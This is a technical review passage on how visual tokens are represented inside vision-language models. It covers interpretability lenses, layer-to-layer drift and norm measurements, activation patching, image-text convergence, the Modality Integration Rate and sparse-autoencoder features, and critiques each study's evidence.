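LogitLens does worst at the input, where this comparison matters most. In the nine frozen combinations, it stays below 25 percent in the lower layers, though it reaches 60 to 80 percent in the late layers of the OLMo models. Because the unembedding matrix is designed for the last layer, a low score in early layers is only weak evidence against a resemblance to text.

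EmbeddingLens results vary with the language model. For the three OLMo combinations, 34 to 62 percent of visual tokens were interpretable from the input onward. The share was 20 to 50 percent for LLaMA3 and below 20 percent for Qwen2. With only 100 patches per model and layer, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, which is too small to explain the difference between OLMo and Qwen2.

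It isn't clear what does explain it. EmbeddingLens also scored 70 percent on Molmo-72B, an off-the-shelf model, and Krojer and colleagues suggest this is because the model contains an OLMo language model. However, Molmo-72B is built on Qwen2-72B. Visual tokens in Qwen2-family models can therefore be close to the embedding table, at least when training also changes the language model's weights.

With LatentLens, the differences between the frozen combinations mostly disappear, and nearly all score between 60 and 85 percent at every layer, including the input. The off-the-shelf models vary more. Molmo-7B-D averages 86 percent, while LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B score between 55 and 62 percent, and two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, only 33 to 35 percent.

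### The Mid-Layer Leap

LatentLens also shows which layer each matching text state came from. Visual tokens at the input mostly match text states from later layers rather than from layer 1, the earliest layer in the collection. For OLMo with SigLIP, most of the nearest states come from layer 8. For Qwen2 with SigLIP, most come from layer 16, regardless of the depth at which the visual token is taken. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. They also found it in all six off-the-shelf models, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the leap is only to layer 4.

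The layer numbers are approximate because the collection skips most layers. A match with layer 8 means layer 8 was closer than layers 4 and 16, but layer 10 might have been closer still. The collection also leaves out the embedding table. But for OLMo with CLIP, the highest cosine similarities with the embedding table were only about 0.07 to 0.15, much lower than those from LatentLens.

Krojer and colleagues attribute the leap to the vision encoder, which has already put each patch in context before the language model receives it. A visual token could therefore resemble text that has passed through several layers. They add that visual tokens change direction only slightly inside the frozen models.

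This slow change explains why the match persists with depth, but doesn't by itself explain why the match exists at the input. One possible explanation is that the language model uses visual tokens mainly in its middle layers. If the tokens barely change direction before those layers, training would have to produce a connector whose outputs already point in directions that work there. The comparison of layers doesn't test this explanation.

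A visual token can be far from every row of the embedding table and still be near states that text produces deeper in the model. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the clearest case, fewer than 20 percent of visual tokens are interpretable with EmbeddingLens, while 74 percent are with LatentLens, averaged over layers. Someone who measured only the distance to the table would call such a token foreign to the language model, when it may only be unusual for the first layer.

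### How near the nearest text is

Even the text state closest to a visual token can have a low cosine with it. Krojer and colleagues plotted this cosine for visual tokens at layer 16. In LLaMA3 with CLIP and Qwen2 with CLIP, the values peak at about 0.15 to 0.2 and again at about 0.35 to 0.4. They suggest that the higher peak may belong to salient objects and the lower one to background. Cosines typically rise with depth, so they are probably even lower at the input.

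A cosine of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees. At that cosine, only 16 percent (0.4²) of the visual token's squared length lies along the direction of its best match. At a cosine of 0.15, the share is about 2 percent.

The limited collection of phrases isn't the main reason for the low values. For 20 visual tokens in OLMo with CLIP, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the best phrases over six rounds and kept the versions with the highest cosines. The cosine rose for 17 of the 20, but by only 0.017 on average. In one of the best cases, replacing "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" with "grand arched beige building" raised the cosine from 0.415 to 0.463.

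The best of 50,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.07 with a given vector, and the best of 2.5 million about 0.08. A best match of 0.07 in the embedding table, at the low end of the range for OLMo with CLIP, is therefore no closer than chance would produce in a random table of that size. The matched words are better evidence of a real match than the cosine, because a random table would not keep returning words that fit the patch. The cosines of 0.35 to 0.4 at layer 16 are far above what chance would produce.

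Unlike random directions, text states at a given layer share a common component. If visual tokens also have some of it, their cosines with all text from that layer rise together. The Mid-Layer Leap could partly reflect such a component, because LatentLens ranks states from different layers against one another without first subtracting each layer's average. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few extreme entries dominate the cosines and found no systematic evidence of it, but this check could miss a common direction spread over thousands of entries. Such a direction would not explain why the returned words fit the image, but it could affect which layer they come from.

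Because the search ignores length, two vectors can match well in direction and still be very far apart, as could happen with LLaMA3's very long visual tokens.

### What the judge's score measures

GPT-5's verdicts agree fairly well with human ones. It matched the human majority on 84.4 percent of 1,020 examples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. The human annotators were the paper's authors.

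All three lenses are judged by the same lenient criterion. Only one of five words has to fit, and it may name something elsewhere in the image or a concept only loosely related to the patch. LatentLens has a further advantage because its words come from descriptions of images, while the other two lenses' words come from the whole vocabulary, which includes fragments of code and pieces of words in many languages.

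A connector that had completed only 100 of 12,000 training steps scored 12 percent with LatentLens, so the phrases and the lenient rules alone don't produce a score near 68 percent. But a connector trained only to tell whether an object is at the top or the bottom of an image still scored about 38 percent, with the same few generic words, such as "upper" and "background". In the main experiment, by contrast, about two thirds of the matches are concrete, meaning that they name something visible in the marked region.

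A high score also doesn't mean that the language model uses what the words describe. The table below lists the LatentLens scores of four models alongside their caption scores out of 10.

| Model | Interpretable with LatentLens | Caption score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 + DINOv2 | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 74.3% | 6.77 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 72.3% | 6.60 |
| LLaMA3 + SigLIP | 62.3% | 6.95 |

Of the four models, the one with the most interpretable tokens writes the worst captions and the one with the fewest writes the best. Four models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and DINOv2's features may contain less of the information a caption needs. But the interpretability score clearly doesn't measure how well the language model understands the image.

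A causal test would be to change a visual token's direction so that its nearest words change, then check whether the caption changes to match. Krojer and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which they set either the interpretable or the uninterpretable tokens to zero and compared the damage. Some of the language models behaved strangely, and the researchers considered the results too preliminary to publish. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the readings influence the model's output.

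### Images optimized to match a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, take a word and construct an image whose internal representation points in the same direction as the word's, rather than taking an image and looking for words.

They first run the word, say "Jupiter", through Gemma 3 4B and record its hidden state at a chosen layer. From this they subtract the average state of 100 other words, which removes the component that words have in common. On the image side, they subtract the average patch state of a plain grey picture and then combine the patches into one vector, with more weight on those that match the word. Starting from grey, an optimizer changes the pixels over 600 steps to raise the cosine between the two vectors:

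$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; \cos(\mathrm{rep}_\ell(I),\, \mathrm{rep}_\ell(w))$$

Here rep is the centred vector at layer ℓ, I the image and w the word.

A high cosine is weak evidence on its own, because an optimizer with hundreds of thousands of pixel values can usually produce one with meaningless patterns that exploit quirks of one model. Wybitul and colleagues therefore build the image from components at many resolutions and add random shifts and noise during optimization, which favours more natural pictures. They then test the image by having GPT-5, which played no part in the optimization, name what it shows.

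When the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image", GPT-5 recognized more than 50 percent of the animals, 70 percent of the seasons, 50 percent of the activities and 30 percent of the celebrations at layer 1 of 34. Without this hint, it still recognized about 45 percent of the animals, but almost nothing in most other categories. It failed to recognize famous people and nationalities even with the hint.

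The categories are small, with four to ten concepts each. For seasons, random guessing among four answers would give 25 percent. The animal results are the most convincing, since there are many possible answers and the results hold without the hint. Some images show written words rather than the thing itself, particularly among the objects and cities that GPT-5 recognized. These images match the text vector because they contain text, which is a different kind of match from one based on a picture of the object.

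Measuring photographs of dogs shows how closely typical dog pictures match the word "dog", whereas optimization tests whether any recognizable image of a dog can be found that matches the word. Such an image may match far better than any photograph would. Finding one is evidence of a link between the word and its appearance. Failure may only mean that the optimizer got stuck, so Wybitul and colleagues treat their recognition rates as a lower bound.

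Their result is also compatible with separate cones. Subtracting a baseline from each modality removes much of the offset between the groups. The remaining vectors represent how "dog" differs from other words and how a picture of a dog differs from a grey picture, and these differences can align even if the two groups as wholes point in unrelated directions. The result doesn't contradict the Mid-Layer Leap either, because visual tokens can partly match text at the same early layer and still match text from a middle layer better.

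In their one comparison with natural images, Wybitul and colleagues used 100 photographs of apples, 100 of oranges and 100 images of white noise. From the first layer of Gemma, the vector for "apple" had a higher cosine similarity with images of apples than with images of oranges, and the reverse held for "orange". But between about layers 15 and 22, both words had higher cosine similarities with noise than with either fruit. Recognition of the optimized images also collapsed at the two layers tested in that range. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, showed neither problem and matched each word to the correct fruit at every layer.

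## How much each visual token changes from layer to layer

The measurements so far compare images with text. Another kind of measurement compares a single token's hidden state at one layer of the language model with its hidden state at another. The result doesn't depend on how close images and text are, because each token is compared only with itself.

Researchers report two measures of how a visual token's direction changes across layers. Drift is how far the token's state has turned from the vector that entered the first layer. The update rate is how much the state turns between one layer and the next. Both use cosines, and a cosine near 1 means the direction has hardly changed.

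### Drift from the input

Krojer and colleagues measured drift in their nine models with frozen language models by taking the cosine between each token's state and its own input vector, then averaging over all tokens of each kind. The average for text tokens is often below 0.4 by layer 4, while the average for visual tokens often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers. At a cosine of 0.8, the angle is 37 degrees and 64 percent of the state's squared length lies along the input direction, compared with 16 percent at 0.4.

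Text tokens change because the layers have to add context. The word "bank", for example, enters with the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Visual tokens may change less because the vision encoder has already added their context, which is also how Krojer and colleagues explain the Mid-Layer Leap. The drift measurement fits this explanation but can't confirm it. Visual tokens might also change little because a language model trained only on text has nothing useful to add to them, and their larger norms could also slow changes in their direction.

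Visual tokens drift much more in Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images. Their cosine similarity to their own inputs starts at 0.96, presumably after the first layer, and ends at 0.10. For text tokens, it starts at 0.15 and stays low. By the last layers, both kinds of token are nearly orthogonal to their inputs. The main difference is that text tokens lose their original direction almost at once, while visual tokens lose it gradually. Krojer and colleagues write that the visual tokens still change substantially less than text, which is true of the early layers but hardly of the last ones.

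Training the language model may not be what makes visual tokens drift in Qwen2-VL, because Qwen2-VL also differs from the nine frozen combinations in its training data, how it processes images and how much it was trained (1.4 trillion tokens over several stages). A fairer comparison would change only whether the language model is frozen. Krojer and colleagues trained such a variant of OLMo with CLIP, but they used it to compare the words that LatentLens returns, not to measure drift.

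Shukor and Cord compared LLaVA-1.5, which trains its language model, with three variants that keep theirs frozen. They found similar behaviour in all four, including in how much tokens change between layers, and concluded that training the language model does not substantially alter this behaviour. However, LLaVA-1.5 trains its language model on only 665,000 samples. Much longer training might explain why Qwen2-VL differs, but so might one of its other changes.

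### Update rates between neighbouring layers

Drift and update rate are related, but neither determines the other. If a token turns by the same angle at every layer, each time in a new direction unrelated to the earlier ones, the cosines multiply. A cosine of 0.99 between neighbouring layers then gives a cosine of 0.76 with the input after 27 layers, and a cosine of 0.92 gives about 0.10. If every turn is in the same direction, the angles add, and a turn of only 3.1 degrees per layer (a cosine of 0.9985) is enough to reach 0.10 after 27 layers.

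Real models are probably closer to the case of unrelated turns. Shukor and Cord compared the feed-forward outputs of successive blocks in Vicuna for the same token, before they are added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between these outputs was close to zero, so successive blocks push the token in largely unrelated directions.

An early turn also affects the two measures differently. If a text token turns 80 degrees in the first layer and then stops changing, its cosine with its input is low at every later depth, but its update rate is also low from the second layer on. In 2024, Shukor and Cord found roughly this pattern in text tokens, which changed drastically in the first blocks. Image, video and audio tokens changed much less than text across all layers.

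Three ways of combining the tokens gave similar results: averaging the vectors before taking the cosine, averaging the tokens' separate cosines, and taking the median of those cosines. The median cosine was much lower when it was taken over all pairs of tokens at two layers, rather than matching each token with itself. So a high cosine between a visual token and the same token at a later layer doesn't arise simply because all visual tokens are alike.

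Li and colleagues measured update rates in the four models where they had compared norms before and after the connector. In all four, the cosine similarity between consecutive layers was higher for visual tokens than for text tokens, meaning that visual tokens changed direction more slowly.

| Model | Visual norm ÷ text norm at the input | Difference in update rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66 | Large |
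| LLaVA-1.5 | 37 | Large |
| GLM-4.1V | 5.7 | Smaller |
| Kimi-VL | 5.6 | Smaller |

The difference in update rate is larger in the two models with the larger norm gap. Li and colleagues call this strong correlational evidence for their theory that larger norms slow the updates of visual tokens. The evidence is correlational, but calling it strong is generous with only four models. If update rates were unrelated to norms, the two models with the larger norm gap would still have the larger difference in update rate one time in six. The models also differ in many other ways that could affect how fast tokens change direction. A fifth model, Ovis 2.5, has a norm ratio of 46 but nearly identical update rates for images and text.

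A smaller problem is that the GLM row may combine two different models. The paper calls the model GLM-4.1V in its table of norms and GLM-4.5V where it discusses update rates, though this may just be a naming mistake.

Li and colleagues also tracked update rates while training their own LLaVA-style model. The cosine between consecutive layers was high for visual tokens from the start of the first stage and barely changed during it. In LLaVA's recipe the language model is frozen at that stage, so only the connector could have changed the pattern. The cosine was still high after the second stage, when the language model's weights had changed too. This agrees with what Shukor and Cord found in LLaVA-1.5, and is another reason to doubt that brief training on images could produce the drift in Qwen2-VL.

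### How lengths change with depth

The norm gap at the input doesn't have to persist, because text vectors can grow inside the model.

Shukor and Cord plotted the median norm of each kind of token after every block. In the models they trained on a single task, perceptual tokens had larger norms than text tokens at every depth. In the LLaVA variants, their norms were clearly larger only at the beginning.

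Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HiViS*, saw a similar change in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They wanted to speed up text generation with a small draft model that proposes words for the large model to check, and they studied hidden states to decide whether the draft model needs visual tokens. In early layers, visual tokens had much larger and more variable magnitudes than text tokens. By the final layers, the magnitudes were about equal, with those of text tokens slightly larger.

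Xie and colleagues describe this as visual contributions diminishing with depth, but they plotted the magnitude of the hidden states, which doesn't measure how much the visual tokens contribute to the output. In a pre-norm model, a visual token could have forty times the norm of a text token without influencing the answer, or the same norm and determine it.

Visual and text tokens can become similar in length even while the visual tokens grow. Suppose a visual token enters with length 40 and a text token with length 1, and the layers together add a vector of length 100 to each, at right angles to the input. The visual token ends at length about 108 and the text token at about 100, so the ratio between them falls from 40 to 1.08.

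In the same example, the visual token's final cosine with its input is 40/108, or 0.37, because most of its length now comes from the layers' updates. If the updates are at right angles to the input, a token that still has a cosine of 0.8 with its input has grown by only 25 percent. Comparing norm curves with drift curves from the same model would therefore be a useful check on both.

The gap between visual and text norms does not close in every model. In the LLaVA-style baseline that Li and colleagues trained, the two stayed clearly apart throughout the network. That model used a SigLIP encoder, whose output vectors have more than twice the norm of those from the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5. But it also used a different language model, so the encoder may not be the reason.

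### A few tokens with massive norms

The result depends heavily on how a paper summarizes the tokens' norms. For the tokens in an example, Shukor and Cord compared the minimum, median, and maximum norms, and the norm of the tokens' average vector. In the single-task models, the maximum and the norm of the average vector were very high, but the minimum and median were not.

The cause was a few tokens with massive norms. Most were start tokens or separators, as earlier work on text-only language models had found. They occurred among both text and perceptual tokens, and the perceptual ones had larger norms.

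One such token can greatly increase the norm of the average vector. The connectors in the single-task models produce about ten vectors per input. If all ten have length 50 and point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their average has a norm of only 16. If one of them grows to length 1,000, the norm of the average rises to 101, while the median length stays at 50. A reader who saw only the norm of the average would think that the typical token had become six times as long.

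In the LLaVA variants, massive norms appeared mainly in the system message, the fixed instruction that precedes every conversation. Shukor and Cord removed the system message from their analysis because it is the same for all examples. The visual tokens did not seem to have massive norms, and the later survey by Ngnawé and colleagues likewise found no massive activations in LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens.

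Position may explain the difference between the two setups. The single-task models receive the perceptual tokens before the text, so one of these tokens may be in the first position, where language models often develop massive values regardless of the token. In LLaVA, the system message comes first, so its first token would develop these values instead.

Massive tokens affect the mean norm far more than the mean cosine. A cosine is always between -1 and 1, so one unusual token among hundreds barely changes the mean, but a norm has no upper limit. Massive tokens are therefore less likely to distort measurements of drift and update rate than curves of mean norms.

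Shanbhag and colleagues measured the distance between each token's state before and after every layer of PaliGemma-3B, a Google model with 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. Updates to both text and visual tokens were large at layer 0 and small from layer 1 to layer 6. At layer 7, the average update to text tokens jumped, while the average update to visual tokens stayed flat. Shanbhag and colleagues interpret the jump as the model intensively processing text before the image.

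A few start or separator tokens could produce the same jump by acquiring massive norms. At that layer, the average feed-forward update for text tokens is about 100 long. In a prompt with 20 text tokens, a single update of length 2,000 would produce that average even if the other 19 tokens hardly changed. The median update would show which explanation is right. The average for visual tokens would be less sensitive to a few large updates, because each image has 1,024 visual tokens.

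### Copying early states into late layers

If visual tokens change little from layer to layer, their early states should work in place of their late ones. Shanbhag and colleagues tested this in PaliGemma-3B using activation patching. They ran the model normally and stored the hidden states from layers 2 to 4. In another run, they replaced the states at layers 15 to 17 with the stored ones, either at all visual positions or at all text positions. Then they compared the model's output probabilities with those from the normal run. Each sample had only 100 to 200 images.

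They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The mean was 0.20 for visual tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. If the normal run is certain of the next word and the divergence uses natural logarithms, a value of 0.20 means that the patched run still gives that word a probability of 82 percent. At 34.23, the probability is about one in a million billion.

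The figure for text is weak evidence of how fast text tokens change. The patch covers every text position, including the last one, which the model uses to predict the next word. Overwriting that position in the final layers forces the model to predict from a state that has passed through only a few layers, which is bound to ruin the output. Visual positions, by contrast, can affect the output only through later attention sublayers, and very few of these remain after a patch in the last three layers.

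Shanbhag and colleagues take the small effect for visual tokens as proof that visual representations undergo little or no transformation. But it could also mean that the late layers hardly use the visual positions, so it would make little difference what the patch put there. Perhaps the text positions have already collected the relevant visual information by then.

Some of their other results favour the second explanation. The cosine between consecutive layers is high for visual tokens up to layer 10, then declines to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15, which is a turn of 24 degrees. Updates to visual tokens become much larger in layers 15 to 17, which are the layers that the patch overwrites. So the early states probably aren't close copies of the late ones, even though swapping them barely affects the output.

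Shanbhag and colleagues also copied early visual states into the middle layers, which gave a mean divergence of 0.89, over four times the effect in the late layers. Similarity alone doesn't explain this difference, since the early states should be closer to the middle ones than to the late ones. Copying into the middle layers leaves more layers that can read the visual positions, and those layers may also rely on them more.

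Attention measurements don't clearly show how much weight the model gives to the image. In PaliGemma-3B, the final token's average attention to a visual token was between 0.0002 and 0.0009 in most layers, compared with about 0.005 for a text token. But an image has 1,024 visual tokens, so at 0.0005 each they would together receive about half of all the attention. The average was highest, at 0.0013, in layer 16, which is one of the patched layers. That figure can't be right for 1,024 tokens, because they would receive 133 percent of the attention. Either the measurement used fewer visual tokens or the average means something else.

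In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Xie and colleagues found that attention to visual tokens drops sharply in the first layers and stays low afterwards. In the same model, Shukor and Cord skipped the feed-forward networks for visual tokens from a chosen layer onward, and performance fell only slightly. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the patching test, because skipping an update does little harm either if the update is small or if no later layer uses that position.

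Overwriting the visual positions in the late layers with states from an unrelated image would help tell the explanations apart. If the output still barely changed, the late layers would not be using those positions. If the answer changed to fit the other image, the late layers would be using them, and the early states of the correct image would be good substitutes for the late ones.

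## Whether image and text representations converge with depth

Some papers report that image and text representations merge inside the language model, while others report that they stay separate in every layer. Drift and update rate can't show which is right, because they compare each token only with itself. The studies below instead compare visual tokens with text tokens at the same layer.

### Growing similarity without a training objective

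In 2024, Shukor and Cord found evidence for both views in the same models. The average image and text vectors had the low cosines reported earlier, and a two-dimensional map of the tokens at layer 24 showed separate groups. But they also took the highest cosine between any visual token and any caption token for each image and its caption, then averaged these values over all examples. This average rose most in the middle blocks and was highest in the deep ones.

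The similarity between the connector's outputs and text states also rose at every layer during the connector's training. Shukor and Cord called this effect implicit multimodal alignment because no term in the loss rewards such similarity.

The maximum cosine is a poor measure of how similar typical image and text tokens are. Ten visual tokens and a 20-token caption make 200 pairs, and the maximum can rise while the other 199 cosines stay the same. But when Shukor and Cord applied the unembedding matrix to the states at each layer in the same study, the resulting word probabilities for image and text moved further apart with depth.

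Shukor and Cord looked for the source of the alignment inside the blocks, before each sublayer's output is added to the residual stream. Image and text vectors were much more alike there than in the residual stream. Their cosine similarity reached 0.45 in a single-task model and 0.58 in a LLaVA variant, compared with 0.1 and 0.15 in the residual stream, and was highest after self-attention.

Similar updates make the directions of different vectors more similar. If two perpendicular vectors of length 10 receive the same update of length 5, perpendicular to both, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.2. This can happen without the update translating anything from image to text. An attention output is a weighted average over earlier positions, so two tokens in the same sequence can receive similar updates just because they attend to some of the same positions.

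Shukor and Cord also found that models whose image and text representations were more similar did better on benchmarks and described fewer objects that weren't in the image. They suggest that poor alignment is one of the main causes of such errors. But part of the evidence comes from successive checkpoints of one model, where almost anything that improves during training will correlate with performance. They found the same pattern across variants of LLaVA-1.5, which is better evidence, but they tested only a few variants.

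### Models trained on images and text from the start

If the connector caused the separation between image and text representations, the separation should be smaller in models without a connector. Serra and colleagues compared Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained on images and text together from the start, with four models that began as ordinary language models.

| Model | Origin of the language model | Median image-text cosine, early to late layers | Cluster homogeneity, early to late layers |
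|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B and 34B | Trained from scratch on both | Below 0.10 throughout | 1 throughout |
| Emu3-8B | Trained from scratch on both | 0.2 to 0 | 1 throughout |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B | 0.2 to 0.5 | Almost 1 to about 0.6 |
| Pixtral-12B, Janus-1.3B, VILA-U-7B | Existing language models | Rises, as in LLaVA | Late clusters contain both |

The homogeneity score comes from a clustering algorithm that doesn't know which states are images. It estimates how densely the states lie around each point, finds the peaks of that density, and assigns every state to a peak. If M is the modality of a state, K its cluster and H the entropy, the score is

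$$h = 1 - \frac{H(M \mid K)}{H(M)}$$

The score is 1 when every cluster contains only images or only text, and 0 when a state's cluster gives no information about its modality.

LLaVA's score of 0.6 is still far from complete mixing. With equal numbers of image and text states, a score of 0.6 could mean that every cluster is 92 percent one modality and 8 percent the other, or that 60 percent of the states are in pure clusters and the rest are in evenly mixed ones. In both cases, most states have neighbours mainly from their own modality.

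Separation is stronger in the models without a connector, so the connector can't be the whole cause. It may still contribute in models that have one, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the six models also differ in encoder, data and training objective. Serra and colleagues also fine-tuned Emu3 themselves, because its developers had released separate versions for generating and understanding images.

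Serra and colleagues propose three causes of the separation in Chameleon and Emu3: these models must predict image tokens as well as words, they learned both modalities from scratch, and their image codes describe local visual detail rather than meaning. Predicting image tokens isn't enough by itself to cause the separation, because VILA-U is also trained to predict them and its image and text states become more similar with depth. Janus generates images too, but it reads them through a separate pathway, so it is a weaker counterexample. The other two causes are harder to tell apart, because Chameleon and Emu3 have both and the remaining four models have neither.

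Text tokens can use the image even when image and text representations stay separate. In Chameleon-7B, much of the image information reaches the text through one special token that marks the end of the image. When Serra and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to this token, the model's question-answering score fell from 0.51 to 0.25 and its COCO captioning score from 0.48 to 0.04. The same change had almost no effect on LLaVA-OneVision, which failed completely only when text could not attend to any part of the image.

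### Image tokens inside and outside the sequence

*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, June 2026) compares placing visual tokens in the input sequence with two other ways of connecting an encoder to a language model. All three designs use the same encoder, data and training recipe.

The standard design puts the connector's outputs into the sequence once, and every layer then updates them. In the two alternatives, the sequence contains only text, and each layer has a separate connector that gives it its own version of the encoder's vectors. In one alternative, the existing attention sublayers attend to these vectors as well as to the text. The other, modelled on DeepMind's Flamingo, adds new attention blocks whose contribution depends on a learned gate.

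Suharitdamrong and colleagues projected the image and text states at each layer onto three principal components. In the standard design, the two modalities formed separate cones in the middle layers and merged in the final ones, but in both alternative designs they stayed separate at every layer.

This contrast follows largely from the designs. In the alternatives, the image vectors at layer 20 come straight from that layer's own connector rather than from the image vectors at layer 19, so they can't gradually converge with the text vectors. The connectors could learn to produce vectors close to text vectors, but, as in LLaVA, the training loss doesn't reward this.

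Image vectors also don't seem to need to merge with text for a model to perform well. The standard design did best overall, but the design that uses the existing attention sublayers came close, even though its image vectors never merged with text. The difference was largest on video and on images that contain writing.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that convergence between image and text representations may help the standard design read text in images. When they removed the finest spatial detail from the visual states, the standard design's performance fell much more than that of the others, particularly on text and charts. This links its advantage to fine detail, but the experiment didn't test whether convergence also contributes.

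The evidence for merging is also limited to plots, with no measured distance between image and text representations. All the plots come from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, although the benchmark results cover larger models too.

### The Modality Integration Rate

Huang, Dong and colleagues proposed the Modality Integration Rate in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* to judge the first stage of training without running the second. The calculation uses 100 images and a set of news texts by default, and has four steps.

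First, at each layer k, the average length of the text vectors sets a scale. If there are s text vectors t, the scaling factor is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{s}{\sum_{j=1}^{s} \lVert t_{k,j} \rVert}$$

Dividing every vector by the average length of the text vectors at its layer gives the text vectors an average length of 1 and leaves the ratio of visual to text length unchanged.

Next, tokens whose lengths lie more than three standard deviations from the mean drop out. The third step computes the Fréchet distance between the remaining visual and text vectors:

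$$D_k = \lVert \mu_v - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_v \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is each group's average vector and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how the group spreads around its average. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The final score is the logarithm of the sum of these distances over all layers, and a lower score means a smaller gap.

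Huang and colleagues found that the distance shrinks over the first several layers of most models and is small from the middle layers on. This sounds like convergence in meaning, but length could produce much of it. If a and b are the root mean square lengths of the visual and text vectors after scaling, the distance must satisfy

$$(a-b)^2 \le D_k \le (a+b)^2$$

At LLaVA-1.5's input, visual tokens are 37 times as long as text tokens. If a text token has length 1, the squared distance between it and a visual token is between 1,296 and 1,444, whatever their directions. If both have length 1, it is between 0 and 4. Xie and colleagues found that lengths in LLaVA-1.5-7B are about equal by the final layers, so the squared distance would fall sharply by then even if image and text remained orthogonal.

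Huang and colleagues kept the difference in length on purpose. They argue that this difference affects the directions of later states through the residual stream, so a cosine-only measure would miss it. The choice is reasonable for a general indicator of training quality, but the first layers can dominate the sum as a result.

To validate the score, Huang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models in different ways and computed the score after the first stage of training. They then gave the models the same second stage and tested them on benchmarks. Most of the models followed LLaVA-1.5, and some followed ShareGPT4V, whose first stage also trains the language model and half of the encoder. The table shows four of the comparisons. The benchmark averages cover seven tests in the learning-rate row and nine in the other rows, so only numbers within a row are directly comparable.

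| Change in the first stage | Modality Integration Rate | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length from 15 to 181 | 3.588 to 3.218 | 63.8 to 64.4 |
| Learning rate from 0.003 to 0.0003 | 3.575 to 2.808 | 58.7 to 60.0 |
| Connector from Q-Former to two-layer network | 3.673 to 3.182 | 53.7 to 63.9 |
| Language model from frozen to fully trained | 3.001 to 2.656 | 64.0 to 65.9 |

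(A Q-Former is a small transformer that gathers information from the encoder's vectors into a set of output vectors.)

The Modality Integration Rate fell in every case where benchmark performance improved. It also tracked benchmark performance better than the training loss did when Huang and colleagues varied the amount of data for LLaVA-1.5. The loss kept falling as they added image-caption pairs, but benchmark performance and the Modality Integration Rate both levelled off at 800,000 to 1 million pairs.

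Still, the score is only loosely related to the benchmark average. Lowering the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0003 reduced the score from 2.990 to 2.808 without changing the benchmark average. The model with the shortest captions and the model with the Q-Former had similar scores, 3.588 and 3.673, but their benchmark averages differed by ten points. The score may be useful for choosing between versions of one recipe, which is how Huang and colleagues tested it. They also proposed small calibration layers that lower the score. Adding these layers tests more directly whether the gap between image and text representations matters.

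Huang and colleagues also checked whether the text has to match the images. They paired the same 100 photographs once with their own captions and once with unrelated news text cut to the same length, and the scores were almost the same. They present this as an advantage, because any convenient sample will do. It also means that the score measures how images in general differ from text in general, and doesn't measure whether a photograph of a dog resembles a sentence about dogs.

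### Features learned from text

One way to look for content shared by images and text is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a language model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Many features respond to a recognizable topic, such as dogs, and researchers use another language model to describe each one briefly. If an autoencoder trained only on text can also rebuild visual tokens from a few features, those tokens must resemble the text states it was trained on.

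Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, trained only a linear connector between a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They then applied existing autoencoders for this language model to the visual tokens at every layer. As a baseline, they gave the model text containing the same information as the image.

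Venhoff and colleagues measured the error in reconstructing each visual token and the share of features that were active, using 5,000 examples. For another 1,000 examples, they took the three most active features across the visual tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the image. They excluded features that respond to a large share of inputs. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that visual tokens map fully onto the language model's features around that layer and are misaligned with them in earlier layers.

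A vector's length could affect the first two measures. The reconstruction error is a squared distance, so a vector ten times as long has a hundred times the error if the autoencoder misses the same fraction of it. A long vector can also activate more features. The descriptions are better evidence because they depend on what the strongest features represent.

The late alignment could be compatible with the finding of Krojer and colleagues that most visual tokens have fitting matches among text states from the input onward. Their method searches text states from many layers, whereas each autoencoder contains only the features of its own layer. Visual tokens at the input resemble text from the middle layers (the Mid-Layer Leap described earlier), so an autoencoder for layer 2 would miss this resemblance even if one for layer 18 detected it. Applying the layer-18 autoencoder to the visual tokens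 at the input would test this explanation directly.

In the frozen models that Krojer and colleagues measured, visual tokens change little before the middle layers, while text tokens change a great deal. If Gemma behaves the same way, image and text converge mainly because the text states move towards directions that the visual tokens had from the start.

The alignment at layer 18 does not generalize to all models. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) again found late alignment with Gemma's autoencoders, but none at any depth with those for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. The norms of the visual tokens might explain the difference. Krojer and colleagues found norms above 100,000 at the input of a related LLaMA model. If the connector that Kravets and colleagues trained for LLaMA also produces vectors with very large norms,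 the reconstruction error could stay high at every layer, regardless of the vectors' directions.

Kravets and colleagues then added the reconstruction error to the connector's training loss, while keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. Visual tokens now fitted the text autoencoders from the start in every language model they tried. On average, the most active features matched something in the image more than three times as often as before. The effect on benchmarks was mixed. Results were slightly worse for the smallest Gemma model and better on most tests for LLaMA.

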